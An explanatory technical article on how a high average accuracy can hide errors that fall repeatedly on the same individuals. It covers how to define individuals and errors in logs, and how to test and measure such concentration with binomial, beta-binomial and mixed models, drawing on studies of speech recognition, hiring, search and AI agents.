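# Repeated errors that fall on the same individuals, and how to measure them behind an average accuracy figure

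## Why a high average accuracy can hide people who are failed every time

Accuracy is the share of a system's decisions that are right, so it is an average over everyone the system serves. It is the usual figure for judging face recognition, speech recognition, hiring software and similar tools. Error concentration is the degree to which a system's errors fall on a few individuals instead of spreading over many. A very accurate system can still fail the same few people repeatedly, and its accuracy does not show whether it does.

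Two systems that each serve 1,000 people, 100 times per person, can both be right 98% of the time and still distribute their 2,000 errors very differently. In the even system, errors fall at random, so each person meets two on average, about 130 people meet none, and about 15 meet six or more. The concentrated system works perfectly for 980 people and fails the other 20 on all 100 of their uses. If these systems ran airport gates, most travellers using the even system would have seen the gate stay shut once or twice and would think it slightly unreliable. Almost everyone using the concentrated system would think the gate flawless, although it would never open for the same 20 people.

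### The mean and the spread

An occasion is one chance for the system to be right or wrong about a person, such as a border crossing, a job application or a request to a language model. The individual error rate of person i, written pᵢ, is the long-run share of that person's occasions on which the system fails them. In the even system, pᵢ is 0.02 for everybody, although the share of failures that one person sees in 100 occasions may be zero or 6%. In the concentrated system, pᵢ is 1 for 20 people and 0 for the rest.

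Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, gave these quantities a formal definition. They had in mind people who face many automated decisions over time, such as internet users who see a long series of targeted advertisements, or pupils who apply to several schools. One person's error rate is the chance of a wrong decision about that person, averaged over the decisions. The overall error rate is the average of those individual rates over people. With n people who all have the same number of occasions:

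overall error rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Accuracy is one minus this number, so only the sum of the individual rates affects it. Take one percentage point off one person's rate and add it to another's, and accuracy stays where it was, however badly the system already treats the second person. (Where people differ in how often they use the system, each counts in proportion to their occasions. The frequent users then weigh most, and the spread is still lost.)

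The same problem has come up in testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. There the failures repeat on the same tasks instead of the same people, but the arithmetic is the same. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the remaining quarter. Its average success rate is 35%, the same as that of an agent that succeeds 35% of the time on every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects to average success rates because an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks gets the same score as one that fails at random equally often.

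### What happens when people come back

In either system, a person picked at random has a 2% chance of an error on a single occasion, however the errors are spread across people. The spread starts to matter when the same person uses the system again.

Suppose that person i's failures are independent of one another once pᵢ is given, as successive tosses of one biased coin are. The chance that the system fails this person k times running is then pᵢ multiplied by itself k times, or pᵢᵏ. For a person picked at random, the chance is the average of these powers:

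chance of k failures running = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + pₙᵏ) / n

For k of two or more, raising the overall error rate to the power k gives the correct chance of k failures in a row only if everyone has the same error rate. Otherwise the result is too low, because the curve of pᵏ bends upwards, so high rates add more to the average than low rates take away. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. As *The grand picture behind Jensen's inequality* (2022) sets out, when a curve's slope keeps rising, the average of its values is at least its value at the average point, with equality only when all the points coincide. The chance of k failures in a row also can't exceed the overall error rate, because no pᵢ is larger than 1 and so pᵢᵏ is never larger than pᵢ.

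For k = 5 and an overall error rate of 2%, the chance that a user gets five errors in a row is at least 0.02⁵, about 3 in a billion, and at most 2%. The even system has the minimum and the concentrated system the maximum, which is more than six million times higher, although their accuracy is the same. Over all 100 occasions, the chance that any of the even system's 1,000 users gets a run of five errors is only about 3 in 10,000. In the concentrated system, 20 people are in such a run from the first day.

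Many other spreads lie between these extremes. Each row below describes a system with 1,000 users and 98% accuracy.

| Individual error rates | Chance of a second failure after a first | Chance that a random person fails five times running |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 2% | 2% | 3 in a billion |
| 200 people at 10%, the rest at 0 | 10% | 2 in a million |
| 40 people at 50%, the rest at 0 | 50% | about 1 in 800 |
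| 20 people at 100%, the rest at 0 | 100% | 1 in 50 |

The middle column comes from a result that is older than most of the systems in question. In the 1980s engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the finished versions vote. The hope rested on the versions failing independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let the chance of failure differ from one input to another and proved that separately written versions fail independently only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. Otherwise joint failures are more common than independence would give, and the excess is exactly the variance of the failure probability across inputs. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, restate this as the chance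 that a second version fails where a first has failed:

chance of a second failure after a first = mean + variance / mean

If we replace inputs with people and program versions with occasions, the formula gives the chance that someone who has just met an error will meet another. In the even system, the variance is zero and the chance is 2%. In the concentrated system, the variance is 0.0196, which divided by 0.02 is 0.98, and adding the mean makes 100%. A help desk that knows only the accuracy figure and tells a caller that the error was a one-in-fifty accident is therefore right about the even system but wrong about every caller from the concentrated one. Popov and Littlewood note that the parameters of Eckhardt and Lee's model are hard to estimate, which leaves it essentially conceptual. The same difficulty arises with people, because an analyst can't observe pᵢ directly and sees only counts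 of errors. Those counts differ by luck alone, so a statistical test has to come before any claim of concentration.

The coin-toss assumption is also questionable. Milletarì and Kundu make it explicitly for repeated runs of an agent, where each run starts afresh, but people's dealings with a system often do not. A wrong entry in a file may make the next error more likely, in which case long runs of failure are more common than the formula gives. A successful complaint may prevent the next error, which makes long runs rarer.

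*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced a score that reverses this calculation. The score, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. With k = 5, the concentrated system scores higher than the other, 98% to 90%, because 980 of its users never encounter an error. The score fairly describes what those 980 people get, but it can rise as errors concentrate on fewer people, so measuring repeated failure requires counting the failures directly.

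The case against concentrating errors on the same people is that each further error can do a person more harm than the last. If every error did equal harm and the harms simply added up, concentrated and scattered errors would be equally bad. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three companies and ten excellent candidates. If all three wrongly reject the same two people, each company has an error rate of 20% and two people have no job offer. If each company wrongly rejects a different pair, the error rates are still 20% but everyone has at least two offers. Going from no offers to one usually matters far more to a person than going from one to two, yet both steps change the average error rate by the same amount. This literature uses the term systemic failure for cases where every system in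 a set fails the same person, as happens to the two candidates without an offer. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, warn against neglecting such people because overall accuracy looks good, and they consider the problem perhaps most pressing when the systems are highly accurate.

### Group gaps, unstable answers and concentration

Concentration is different from a gap between groups, meaning a difference in average error rate between, say, men and women or the speakers of two dialects. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a system has an error rate of 1% for each of 500 men and 3% for each of 500 women. The threefold gap may well be unjust, but if errors are independent, a woman's chance of five failures in a row is only about 24 in a billion. Now suppose the concentrated system's 20 unlucky users are ten men and ten women. Accuracy is 98% for both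 sexes, so an audit by sex finds no gap, even though the system still fails those 20 people every time.

Finer categories do not automatically solve this. Kearns and his co-authors repeat an example from earlier work, in which a society is split equally between men and women and between blue and green people. If a classifier wrongly marks every innocent blue man and green woman for jail, but no innocent green man or blue woman, its false positive rate is the same for both sexes and both colours. Checking the four combinations would expose this, but errors can be hidden in the same way within each combination, and only checking each person would rule that out. Speicher, Heidari and Grgic-Hlaca (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, use inequality indices from economics to split the inequality between individuals into a part between groups and a part within them.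 They show that reducing only the part between groups can increase the part within them.

Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) studied how errors concentrate on individuals within a single group in speaker recognition, the technology that checks who is talking. *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* gave the name "goats" to speakers whom a system has particular trouble recognising and who account for a disproportionate share of its misses. They looked for goats only among women recorded through one type of microphone, so that differences of sex or equipment would not be mistaken for differences between speakers. They doubted that goats form a distinct class and thought a continuum more likely, so an example with 20 people at a 100% error rate and everyone else at zero probably exaggerates the divide.

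Unstable answers are a separate problem. A system is unstable about a person if the same question gets different answers on different days, or if retraining the model on slightly different data would reverse the decision. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) illustrates this with 100 models trained on resampled versions of the same data. All 100 make the same prediction about one individual, but they disagree so much about another that the prediction is arbitrary. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes the issue as whether an equally valid model could have made a different prediction, regardless of whether the prediction is correct, so even 100 models that agree about a person can all be wrong.

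A system whose errors fall on the same people can therefore score better on stability than one whose errors are spread evenly. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's outcome consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of successes p̂, computing (2p̂ − 1)² and averaging over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If we replace tasks with people, the even system scores about 0.92 and the concentrated system scores 1.00, correctly, because each person gets the same outcome every time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, also reports how often all attempts at a case return the same verdict, "correct or not", because the usual repeated-run scores do not distinguish a system that varies from one that is consistently wrong. A person who gets a wrong answer from the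 even system can try again and will get a correct one 98% of the time, but trying again never helps the 20 people whom the concentrated system fails.

### The systems behind the evidence

Speaker recognition research has included per-person analyses since the 1990s, but Harrington, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems*, still find it necessary to argue that overall error figures mask differences between speakers. For automatic transcription, Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, analyse recordings of thirteen British men speaker by speaker, and *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) concerns users who must repeatedly correct the transcript. Toups and colleagues use data from commercial services that classify text,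 images and spoken commands, and Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) lists hiring, lending and voice assistants as settings where a person would be shut out if every provider failed them. The remaining evidence comes from watchlists, identity checks, language models and recommender systems. Some of this evidence does not track individuals. Each row in the commercial data is a single text, image or recording, and each row in an agent benchmark is a task, but a claim about people needs records that link each person's repeated encounters with a system.

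## Decide who the individual is, what counts as an error and which occasions to count

To count repeated failures, an analyst needs to know which individual each row of a record belongs to, whether it shows a success or a failure, and why it should count as a separate occasion. Software often settles all three by default. For example, when a log holds account numbers and error codes, accounts become the individuals and error codes become the errors. Any of these defaults can hide a concentration of errors on the same individuals, or make one appear where there is none.

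### Whose errors to count

The natural unit to count is whoever bears the repeated harm, usually a person. Most records instead identify a stand-in, such as an account, a device, a voice or a single input.

When several people share an account, its error rate is an average of theirs. If a system fails one partner in a couple on every request and never fails the other, and both use it equally often, their joint account shows an error rate of 50%. Shared accounts therefore make errors look more evenly spread across people than they are. When one person has several accounts, repeated errors can look like isolated bad luck. Someone who gets locked out ten times and opens a new account each time appears as ten users with one error each. If the accounts stay in use side by side, the person counts several times in any average over users, and each account may have too few occasions for a reliable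 estimate of its error rate.

Identifiers that don't rely on accounts can also fail to match individual people. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected students' reports on their own ChatGPT conversations through a browser extension. The extension creates a random identifier when installed and keeps it in that browser, so the study could count a student with two laptops as two participants, or two students sharing a browser as one.

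Accounts also send requests that no person made. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a burst of failures in Google's office software that came from an outside application for synchronising mailboxes. The application could not handle large mailboxes and retried without pause, so a handful of accounts accumulated failures while their owners could still read their email. In another case, a Gmail user had given many outside services access to the account, and their combined requests locked the owner out. Hauer and colleagues thought it unreasonable to call that an outage of Gmail, but the owner still experienced a run of failures. Whether to count it depends on whether the analyst wants to judge Gmail or to find the people who can't use it.

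The unit also determines how large the sample really is. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, analysed 202 conversations between chatbots and four German-speaking users, containing 11,639 message-reply pairs. The study tested 113 associations between measurements of the text and labels such as "manipulative". When it treated every pair as independent, 65 associations passed the usual screening for significance. Schessl then repeatedly resampled whole conversations at random to see how much each association depended on which conversations were in the sample, and only 35 of the 65 remained significant.

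Even those 35 associations depended on which users were included. One user had supplied 79.1% of the pairs. Without that user, 40 associations looked significant in the simple test and 13 held up, only eight of which were among the original 35. Eight of the 35 changed direction when Schessl left out one of the users, and 15 failed when the resampling drew users instead of conversations. Schessl calls this last check coarse because it has only four people to draw from, and more messages from the same four would not make it finer.

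The choice of unit does not always matter this much. In three public collections of human conversation, the simple test and the conversation-level test agreed on nearly every association. But in one collection, 303 of the 439 speakers took part in more than one conversation, so even whole conversations were not independent samples of people.

### What counts as an error

Counting errors requires knowing the right answers, which many records don't include. A recorded rejection or refusal did happen, but it may have been correct. For example, rejections of job applicants can be counted as errors only once someone shows that the applicants were qualified. It's safer to name the count after the event, such as "rejections", and argue separately that the events were mistakes.

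Where there is no ground truth, users can report whether they achieved their goal. In Ojewale and colleagues' two-week pilot, 26 students submitted 206 reports, each giving a conversation's purpose, its outcome and a satisfaction score. The researchers counted a failure only when the student's note or score showed that the goal had not been met, never from the transcript alone. By this standard, 23.1% of the tasks failed, although average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5. Asking about satisfaction would therefore give quite a different picture of the same person's experience from asking about goals, and neither would catch a false answer that the student believed.

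Complaints are a weaker basis for counting errors, because they also depend on who bothers to complain. Hauer and colleagues point out that some users stop sending requests during an outage. Complaint records can therefore make errors look concentrated on a few people who write often, while leaving out someone who gave up after the third failure.

Technical failures need a definition too. Hauer and colleagues counted any failure a user might notice, even an unusually late notification of a new email. They took about a year to introduce their measure across Google's office products, and spent most of that time deciding which operations to include and whether a user could see them fail.

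A language model can also act as judge, but it should assess each occasion without seeing the others. The judge in Schessl's study received a summary of the whole conversation and its own five preceding verdicts, and Schessl warns that the labels may persist partly for that reason. In a count of repeated errors, such a judge could create the repetition being measured. A judge that keeps misreading one person's dialect does more damage than one that errs at random, because its mistakes all fall on that person. Random mistakes raise everyone's apparent error rate by a similar amount and make differences between people harder to see.

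### Weighting occasions or people

Suppose 100 heavy users make 1,000 requests each and get errors in 1% of them, while 900 light users make 10 requests each and get errors in 20%. The system gets 2,800 of 109,000 requests wrong, so its error rate per occasion is 2.6%. If every person counts equally, the average individual error rate is 18.1%. A support team can use the 2.6% figure to estimate what share of requests will go wrong, while 18.1% is the error rate that a user picked at random can expect.

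In one set of Google data, 99% of active users made fewer than 100 requests each, and the remaining 1% made 62% of all requests. So the share of successful requests, a common measure of reliability, mostly reflected what happened to that 1%.

Hauer and colleagues replaced it with a measure based on time. After a successful request, they count the service as up for that user until the next request, and after a failed one they count it as down. If the next request comes too late (more than 30 minutes later, for Gmail), they treat the user as inactive and count nothing. They then add up the minutes:

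user-uptime = total uptime of all users / (total uptime + total downtime of all users)

Under user uptime, a program that retries a thousand times in a minute adds only a minute of downtime. The formula weights minutes, so someone active for eight hours still counts far more than someone active for ten minutes, although Hauer and colleagues describe it as weighting each user equally. Weighting people equally would require calculating the fraction of each person's active minutes that were downtime, then averaging those fractions. Mukherji (2021) reports in *User Uptime in Practice* that Pinterest also moved to user uptime because its success rate made changes in users' experience hard to see.

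User-uptime is still an average, so it can't show how failures are spread across users. In one outage that Hauer and colleagues describe, both user-uptime and the success rate fell to around 97%. They could not tell from either figure whether 3% of users had been unable to work for an hour, or whether many users had met a few failures that automatic retries mostly hid. When they looked at how much downtime users had experienced, they found that some users had had a significant outage.

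Weighting by person has its own weakness, because a light user's observed error rate is mostly luck. Someone with a true error rate of 20% has about an 11% chance of meeting no error in ten requests. Analysts often respond by dropping everyone below a minimum number of occasions. But some people have few occasions because the system failed them and they stopped using it, so the cutoff can remove the worst-served users. A report that uses a cutoff should give the number of people it excludes and their combined error rate.

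### What a repeat can be

A second failure means different things depending on what stayed the same between the two occasions.

| What comes again | What changes | What a lasting failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| The same input | Only the system's random variation | A difficulty in that input |
| A paraphrase | The wording | A difficulty in the request itself |
| A new task from the same person | The task | Something lasting about the person or their records |
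| The same person or input after an update | The system | A difficulty that the new version shares |

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates with about 100,000 variants each. They had small language models answer each variant several times and took the majority answer, to remove mistakes that occur only on some runs. The remaining failures clustered on few inputs. In a problem about coloured juggling balls, about 82% of one model's failures came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. This finding is about inputs, and it would concern a person only if the troublesome detail kept appearing in that person's requests, as a name or an address might.

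To create paraphrases for *PersonalQuery-Benchmark*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2026) imitated how real people write. From Amazon reviews, they selected users with at least 30 sentences about a product. They reduced each sentence to its grammar, such as the order of its parts of speech, and trained a neural network to place one user's sentences close together and away from those of other users. A user's profile combines the average position of their sentences with how much the sentences vary. A language model then wrote many search queries for each product, all containing the same five key terms. Liang and colleagues picked two users whose profiles differed as much as possible and chose the query that best fit each one. They also built a second profile of how often and in what way each user mistypes, for instance by swapping letters, and used it to make a misspelt version of the query.

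Liang and colleagues ran the benchmark's 6,516 queries on seven search systems. They looked at pairs of queries from two users seeking the same product, where at least one query brought it into the top ten. The other query missed it in 28% of these pairs with BM25, a long-established word-matching method, and in 12% with SPLADE, which learns how to weight and expand the words. Misspellings lowered the share of searches that found the product in the top ten by 10 percentage points for BM25 and 6 for SPLADE. A person's way of writing can therefore decide whether a search works when the need is identical. The benchmark does not establish individual error rates, though, because it compares two contrasting users per product and does not follow one person through many searches.

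Counting errors across new tasks from the same person comes closest to measuring that person's error rate. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models facing unfamiliar data, includes one in which a model predicts the star rating of an Amazon review from its text. The test uses 75 reviews from each of 1,334 people whose reviews were not in the training data, so weighting by review and weighting by person give the same average. The average accuracy was 71.9%, but accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. For the reviewer at the tenth percentile, the model's accuracy was 53.8%, lower than for about nine in ten other reviewers. If the model had the same underlying accuracy for every reviewer, chance variation alone would have put this figure at 65.4%.

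The gap shows that reviewers differ, but the model may not be at fault. Some people may write reviews that give little clue to their rating, as *WILDS* acknowledges. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) later gave a model 20 other reviews by the same person along with the one to be rated, and accuracy rose both on average and at the tenth percentile. So at least part of the difficulty seems to come from personal habits that a model can learn.

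Errors that repeat across versions matter because a provider may promise that the next release will fix a problem. Comparing generations of a system, as Harrington and colleagues do for speaker recognition, can show whether the same people still have trouble. The log should also record the system version for every occasion. Otherwise an unannounced update during a study can make a lasting failure look temporary.

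### Where the records come from

A provider's own logs have the widest coverage, and they include people who never complain. Hauer and colleagues need only a key that links each user's operations, a time, and a status of success or failure. For a chatbot, that status would show only that an answer arrived, not that it was right. Outsiders also rarely see the logs. Google treats its availability figures as proprietary, and the published graphs are rescaled so that readers can compare curves but not see the true levels.

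Recruited participants can report what they wanted, but recruiting them limits the sample size. Ojewale and colleagues had 194 usable conversations from 25 students, an average of fewer than eight each. They had asked for conversations that the students found worth reflecting on, so the 23.1% failure rate applies to those conversations and not to all the students' ChatGPT use.

Benchmarks that keep user identities let anyone repeat the analysis, but they favour prolific writers. *WILDS* includes only reviewers with at least 150 reviews after cleaning, and Liang and colleagues set a minimum of 30 sentences. Both exclude light users, who had the worst error rate in the example above.

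Simulated users, such as the language models that play customers in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, are cheap and can supply as many occasions as an analyst wants. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, tested how lifelike they are. They took about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, summarised what each person was trying to do, and had seven simulators pursue the same goals. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Six of the simulators were general-purpose models playing a user. These averaged between 309 and 2,102 words, and most made far fewer language errors than real people. Simulated users also volunteered more background and gave more positive feedback. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may be too optimistic. The bias could be worse for error concentration than for average accuracy, because if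 a chatbot mainly fails people who write tersely and make mistakes, a simulation leaves out the people the analyst is trying to find.

### How many occasions each person needs

Suppose an analyst wants to tell a person with an error rate of 5% from one with a rate of 25%. The standard error of an observed rate, its typical distance from the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of independent occasions. With ten occasions, that is about 7 percentage points for the first person and 14 for the second, so their results will often overlap. The table uses exact binomial probabilities. Each row shows the result of flagging everyone with at least a given number of errors, and the last column applies that rule to 1,000 people, 980 with a rate of 5% and 20 with a rate of 25%.

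| Occasions each | Flag at | Chance of flagging a 5% person | Chance of missing a 25% person | People flagged wrongly / rightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 errors | 8.6% | 24% | 84 / 15 |
| 16 | 3 errors | 4.3% | 20% | 42 / 16 |
| 34 | 5 errors | 2.6% | 4.9% | 25 / 19 |
| 60 | 10 errors | 0.07% | 4.5% | 1 / 19 |

It takes at least 16 occasions per person to find 80% or more of the badly served while wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of the well served. That may be enough to check one person who has complained. It is far too few for a search through everyone, because the well served are so numerous that they make up most of the people flagged. About 60 occasions per person are enough to produce a list that is nearly all correct. *WILDS* has enough, with 75 reviews per person, but the *MonitrLLM* pilot has only seven or eight conversations per student, which is fewer than even the lowest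 row of the table.

The rate of a rarer error can't be measured for one person. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about ten million runs. No person uses a system that often, so an analyst has to draw conclusions from the pattern of errors across many people.

These numbers assume independent occasions, and successive requests in one sitting seldom are. If ρ is the correlation between one occasion and the next, n occasions carry roughly as much information about a person's error rate as

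n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones, provided the correlation fades steadily with distance. The "manipulative" label in Schessl's conversations had a median ρ of 0.35. At that value, 34 consecutive occasions are worth about 16 independent ones. Occasions from different days and tasks are therefore worth more than a long run from a single afternoon.

### The privacy cost of linking records

Counting errors per person means linking records of what that person did over weeks or months, which makes the data more revealing. A single failed search for a medicine reveals little about the person who made it, but forty searches linked by one identifier may reveal their illness, employer and home town.

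Removing names does not fully solve this, because the content can still identify its writer. Liang and colleagues used their grammar profiles to pick which of two users had written each of a set of held-back sentences. They were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single sentence is therefore weak evidence of who wrote it, but a linked file contains many sentences.

Protecting participants also reduces the data researchers can collect. Ojewale and colleagues let students delete their reports and asked them not to submit sensitive conversations. They also lost 12 of the 206 reports because the transcript links no longer worked. If a chatbot mostly fails people on questions about health or money, a panel with these safeguards will undercount the failures.

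One remedy is to store less data. Hauer and colleagues note that, in the simplest case, their measure requires only the total up and down minutes of all users for each minute of the day. Those totals don't expose anyone, but they also erase the differences between people. To keep those differences, an analyst can store each person's number of occasions and number of errors under a random key and delete the rest. These counts are enough to study how errors are spread, but not to recheck a disputed verdict or look for a cause. Unless someone can trace a key back to its owner, nobody can help the people with high error counts.

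## Test whether the repeated failures exceed chance

Luck alone gives some people more errors than others, just as some people who toss a fair coin 20 times get 14 heads. The independence baseline is the pattern of repeated failures we would expect if each failure were unrelated to who the person is. Counts of repeated failures are evidence that errors are concentrated on certain people only if they differ from this baseline by more than luck can explain.

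### What chance alone predicts

Suppose 1,000 people each use a system 20 times, and it fails on 5% of all occasions. If every occasion carries the same 5% risk for everyone, the number of errors per person follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly y errors in n occasions with error rate μ is

C(n, y) × μʸ × (1 − μ)ⁿ⁻ʸ

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose which y of the n occasions fail. With n = 20 and μ = 0.05, the chance of five or more errors is 0.26%, so about 2.6 of the 1,000 people should have that many. Suppose that 40 do, and that the full counts are as follows. (The last column comes from a model explained below.)

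| Errors in 20 occasions | People expected by chance | People in the log | People expected if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 358 | 563 | 575 |
| 1 | 377 | 196 | 188 |
| 2 | 189 | 101 | 98 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 56 |
| 4 | 13 | 40 | 34 |
| 5 or more | 2.6 | 40 | 50 |

If errors fell by chance, fewer than 2% of such logs would have seven or more people in the bottom row, and practically none would have 40. The top row also differs from the chance baseline, with 563 people having no errors compared with an expected 358. An analyst should choose the threshold of five before seeing the counts, since someone who tries many thresholds will eventually find one that looks alarming.

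The risk is rarely the same on every occasion; an airport gate, for example, may fail more often in poor light. If the risk varies between occasions but not between people, each person's number of errors follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes a count of independent events that can have different probabilities. Suppose everyone has ten occasions with a 1% risk and ten with a 9% risk. The average is still 5%, but the expected number of people with five or more errors falls from 2.6 to 2.0. So when everyone faces the same mix of occasions, the plain binomial slightly overstates how many people would have this many errors by chance, and an excess over its figure is safe to report.

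The same distribution works when each occasion involves a different system. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied it to people who sought several jobs screened by one vendor's algorithms. The observed figure is how often firms X, Y and Z all reject the same applicant. The baseline is how often all three would reject if each considered a different, randomly chosen applicant and kept its usual rejection rate.

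In real logs, people differ in how often and when they use a system, so a computer can build the baseline by shuffling the errors. It reassigns them at random among the occasions within each task or day, counts how many people now have five or more, and repeats this several thousand times. This preserves each person's number of occasions and the error rate of each task or day, and removes only the link between errors and people.

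### How large the excess is

Counting the people above a threshold ignores differences among everyone else, so a better measure is the variance of the error counts, which includes everyone. Under the binomial, this variance is nμ(1 − μ), or 0.95 in the example. The variance in the log is 2.755, which is 2.9 times as large. With this many people and occasions, chance would usually keep the ratio between 0.9 and 1.1. Variation in error counts between people beyond what chance alone would produce is called overdispersion.

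The beta-binomial model explains the surplus by giving each person their own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Each person's errors then occur independently at that person's rate. The variance of the counts becomes

nμ(1 − μ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly one error on a person predicts another error on the same person. In the example, 2.755 = 0.95 × (1 + 19ρ), so 1 + 19ρ = 2.9 and ρ = 0.1.

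The intraclass correlation ρ is also the variance of the individual error rates divided by μ(1 − μ). It is 0 if everyone has the same rate and 1 if the system always fails some people and never fails the rest. At μ = 5% and ρ = 0.1, individual rates have a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, and the chance of a second error after a first, μ + ρ(1 − μ), is 14.5%, nearly three times the overall rate.

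An analyst needs the two parameters of the beta curve to calculate the whole predicted distribution. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives them as μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ, which here equal 0.45 and 8.55. The last column of the table shows the resulting predictions. The predicted number of people with five or more errors is 50, compared with 40 in the log, a difference that sampling variation could easily cause.

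A significance test can't replace ρ, because its result depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Hjort (2026), in *Overdispersed and Markovian Children*, shows this with the number of girls among eight children in each of 38,495 families in nineteenth-century Saxony. The ratio of the observed variance to the binomial variance was only 1.081. The evidence against chance was still very strong, because 99% of the ratios were below 1.016 in 10,000 simulated data sets where all families had the same chance of a girl. With 500 families, a ratio of 1.081 would not have been significant. Hjort's fitted model implies a ρ of about 0.012. Even a ρ this small affects the extremes, as 161 families had eight girls, compared with 117 expected under the binomial.

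Hjort also notes that families with one child can't show any such surplus. This follows from the formula, where (n − 1)ρ is zero when n is 1. A log with only one occasion per person therefore can't be used to measure error concentration, even if it covers millions of people.

Analysts should name the method they use to estimate ρ, because *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (2026) counts more than 25. The choice of method may matter little, though. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compared two methods on 15 language models, each tested on 2,365 items in 32 configurations, and the estimates agreed to within 0.05 for 14 of the models. They differed by 0.12 for the other model, apparently because its accuracy dropped when the prompt included two worked examples. The beta-binomial treats all of one item's trials as interchangeable, and a condition that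 makes every item harder breaks this assumption. In a log of people, an outage that affects everyone would also break it.

Concentration also makes the overall error rate less certain. The 20,000 occasions in the example carry as much information about that rate as 20,000 / 2.9, or about 6,900, independent ones, so its standard error is 0.26 percentage points instead of 0.15. More occasions from the same 1,000 people could never reduce the standard error below 0.22. Milletarì and Kundu derive the equivalent result for AI agents. Repeated runs remove the noise within each task, but only more tasks reduce the uncertainty from differences between tasks.

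Ignoring the correlation can also produce badly wrong estimates. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used repeated labels alone to estimate how often language models mislabel items, then checked these estimates against human labels. A binomial model, which ignores the correlation, underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, with a median shortfall of 0.31. On one benchmark, its uncertainty intervals were about twelve times narrower than those of a beta-binomial model. The beta-binomial model did better but still underestimated the error rate in 26 of the 42 settings.

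### Hard people or hard tasks

Overdispersion does not prove that a system treats people differently, because people may bring it different tasks. Suppose half of the 1,000 people bring only tasks with a 1% risk of failure, and the other half only tasks with a 9% risk. Anyone would get the same result on the same task, yet about 15 people would have five or more errors, and the variance would be 1.64 times the binomial value. (In the Poisson-binomial example, everyone had the same mix of risks, so the variance was slightly lower than the binomial value.)

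To separate the two explanations, an analyst can fit a model with an effect for each person and each task. If pᵢⱼ is the chance that the system fails person i on task j, the usual form is

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = m + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here m is the overall level, uᵢ is how much more error-prone the system is with person i than with the average person on the same task, and vⱼ is the difficulty of task j. The model treats the u's and v's as draws from two normal distributions and estimates the spread of each. If the u's have almost no spread, differences between tasks account for the excess repeated failures. Statisticians call this a crossed logistic mixed model. *Measured or Real?* mentions it as a way to handle item and prompt effects together but leaves it for later work.

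The model works only if people share tasks. In a test where 100 speakers all read the same 50 sentences, every sentence has 100 results and every speaker has 50, so both effects are easy to estimate. In a chatbot log, almost every request is unique, so a failure could equally be due to the person or the request. The analyst must then group requests into types, such as translation or tax questions, and assume that requests of the same type are about equally hard. The model also assumes that a person's disadvantage is the same on every task. If a speech recogniser fails one speaker only on surnames, the analyst must add a term for that combination of person and task type to detect it.

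Adjusting for tasks can also hide a harm. If people with a rare illness ask harder medical questions, the adjusted model may show no person effect even though the system keeps answering them wrongly. Analysts should therefore report the spread between people both with and without the task effects.

### Whether the excess lasts

A simple check on persistence is to split each person's 20 occasions at random into two sets of ten, then correlate the two error counts across people. If only luck separates people, the correlation will be close to zero. For lasting differences, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the value to expect. *CoEval* (2026) uses this formula for panels of AI judges. When single measurements have an average correlation of r with one another, the reliability of a total of k measurements is

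kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.1 and k = 10, this gives a correlation of 0.53 between the two halves. With k = 20 it gives 0.69, so about 69% of the variance in the full counts reflects real differences between people and the rest is luck. People selected for their high counts will therefore tend to have fewer failures next time even if nobody fixes anything, an effect called regression to the mean.

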